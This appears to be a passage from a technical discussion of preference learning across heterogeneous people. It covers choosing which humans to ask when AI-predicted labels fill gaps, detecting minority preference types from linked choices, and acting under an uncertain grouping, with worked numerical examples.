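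*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a more systematic way to choose whom to ask. AI models predict each person's preferences from a profile, and the method collects a limited number of real answers where they should help most. It can give extra weight to a chosen group and to people whose preferences the training data represent poorly. With real answers for 20% of comparisons, it closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average predictive quality between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The preferences were synthetic and the chosen group was a random tenth of the profiles, so the experiments do not show how well the method serves a minority with distinctive values.

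The method can also miss groups that nobody suspects exist. It estimates the error in an AI label by comparing it with other AI models' predictions. If all the models give A a probability of 0.9 for a person who actually picks it 10% of the time, the estimated squared error is 0.09, but the true one is 0.73. The method would then give asking that person a low priority. Reserving part of the budget for people chosen at random would guard against this.

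Recording who produced each demonstration may be the easiest remedy. Suppose 100 drivers each make three drives, and each drive provides 5 nats of evidence. Without names, a minority must produce at least 11 of the 300 drives to be detected, which takes at least four drivers. If the analyst links each driver's drives, one unusual driver is enough on average, provided that the driver's reward type stays the same.

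Linking each person's choices helps even when a single choice gives little information. In the two-option example, one choice per person gives no evidence of a second type. With two choices per person, 5.8% of people pick B twice, compared with 2.2% if everyone belonged to a single type with the same average rate. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct a language model's training objective for differences between people. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) uses annotator identifiers to detect minority groups from patterns of agreement across the crowd. Linking choices reduces privacy, although an arbitrary code for each person is enough.

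### Acting on an uncertain grouping

A system can also act without choosing a single partition. This does not change the detection condition, but it makes crossing the threshold less important. With five minority demonstrations at 5 nats each, the most probable partition has a single cluster, yet each of the five has a 44% probability of belonging to a second type. If a wrong choice loses 2.20 units, picking A for one of these people has an expected loss of about 0.97 units. Asking the person first is worthwhile if the loss from asking is smaller than that, but a system that acts only on the most probable partition would have no reason to ask.

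The same uncertainty helps with new users. Suppose a system assigns a 50% probability to there being a 6% minority like the one in the two-option example. If a new user picks B twice, the probability that this user belongs to the minority rises from 3% to 61%, and the system should start offering B. A system that has settled on one fixed reward for everyone would keep offering A however often the user refused it.

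These gains depend on being able to treat people differently or ask them what they prefer. When one decision must apply to everyone, such as the speed of a shared bus, A still has the higher expected average reward, so keeping the second type in the posterior does not change the decision.
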